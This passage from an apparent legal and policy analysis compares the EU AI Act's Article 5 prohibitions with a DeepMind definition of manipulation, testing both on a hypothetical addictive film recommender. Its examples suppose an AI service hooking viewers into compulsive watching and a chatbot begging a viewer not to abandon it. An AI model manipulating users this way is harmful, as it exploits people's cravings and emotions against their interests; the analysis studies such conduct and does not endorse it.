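Article 5 gained two prohibitions on 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes them as covering AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. It describes no change to point (a), the prohibition on manipulation. A provider breaks the new rules if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated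 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on the new prohibitions are open for comment until 8 January 2027. A tester can check for a prohibited image by looking at the output and asking about consent, but can't check for prohibited manipulation in the same way, because the last three clauses of point (a) depend on what the person understood, what they would otherwise have done and what harm they went on to suffer.

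### The addictive recommender under both

The DeepMind definition covers text from generative AI, and includes recommenders only when they work together with such models. The film recommender would fall under it if the service used a language model to present its suggestions. In that case, the addictive film is likely to change what viewers do, and offering it is manipulative if craving counts as a bias that degrades their decisions. Offering a film that suits the viewer's taste is not manipulative. The definition therefore distinguishes the two rules, which Klenk's carelessness test treated alike.

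DeepMind's measurements might still miss the difference. A polite suggestion to watch the addictive film contains none of the eight tactics, so the count of attempts would be zero. The film would count as a success only if the control group saw something less addictive.

Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique probably qualifies even though no one intended the algorithm to learn it. The clause about decisions is harder to satisfy. On the first evening, the viewer would have watched a film anyway, though a different one. In the two-evening model, the film changes the decision to return for only half of the viewers it hooks. An authority would also have to show that craving impairs the ability to make an informed decision, although these viewers may know exactly what they are choosing.

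Most cases then depend on whether the harm is significant. One extra evening of films is not significant harm, but the guidelines say that addictive design can lead to anxiety, depression and insomnia, and months of compulsive viewing could reach that level. If the viewer is a child, Article 5(1)(b) also applies. It has no clause about informed decisions. One example in the guidelines is a game that uses unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively.

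| What the service does | DeepMind's definition | DeepMind's count of tactics | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggests a film that suits the viewer | not manipulative | zero | allowed |
| suggests an addictive film, and an adult watches one extra evening | manipulative, if craving counts as a bias | zero | allowed |
| keeps an adult watching for months until she is seriously ill | manipulative, if craving counts as a bias | zero | probably prohibited, if craving impairs informed decisions |
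| does the same to a child | manipulative, if craving counts as a bias | zero | probably prohibited |
| has its chatbot beg the viewer not to abandon it, and she watches one extra film | manipulative | at least one | allowed |

The two standards differ most over mild effects on many people. If the service tries to draw ten million adults back for one extra evening each, about five million come back who otherwise would not have. All ten million could count as cases of manipulation under DeepMind's definition, but there may be none under Article 5(1)(a), because no single viewer has suffered significant harm.
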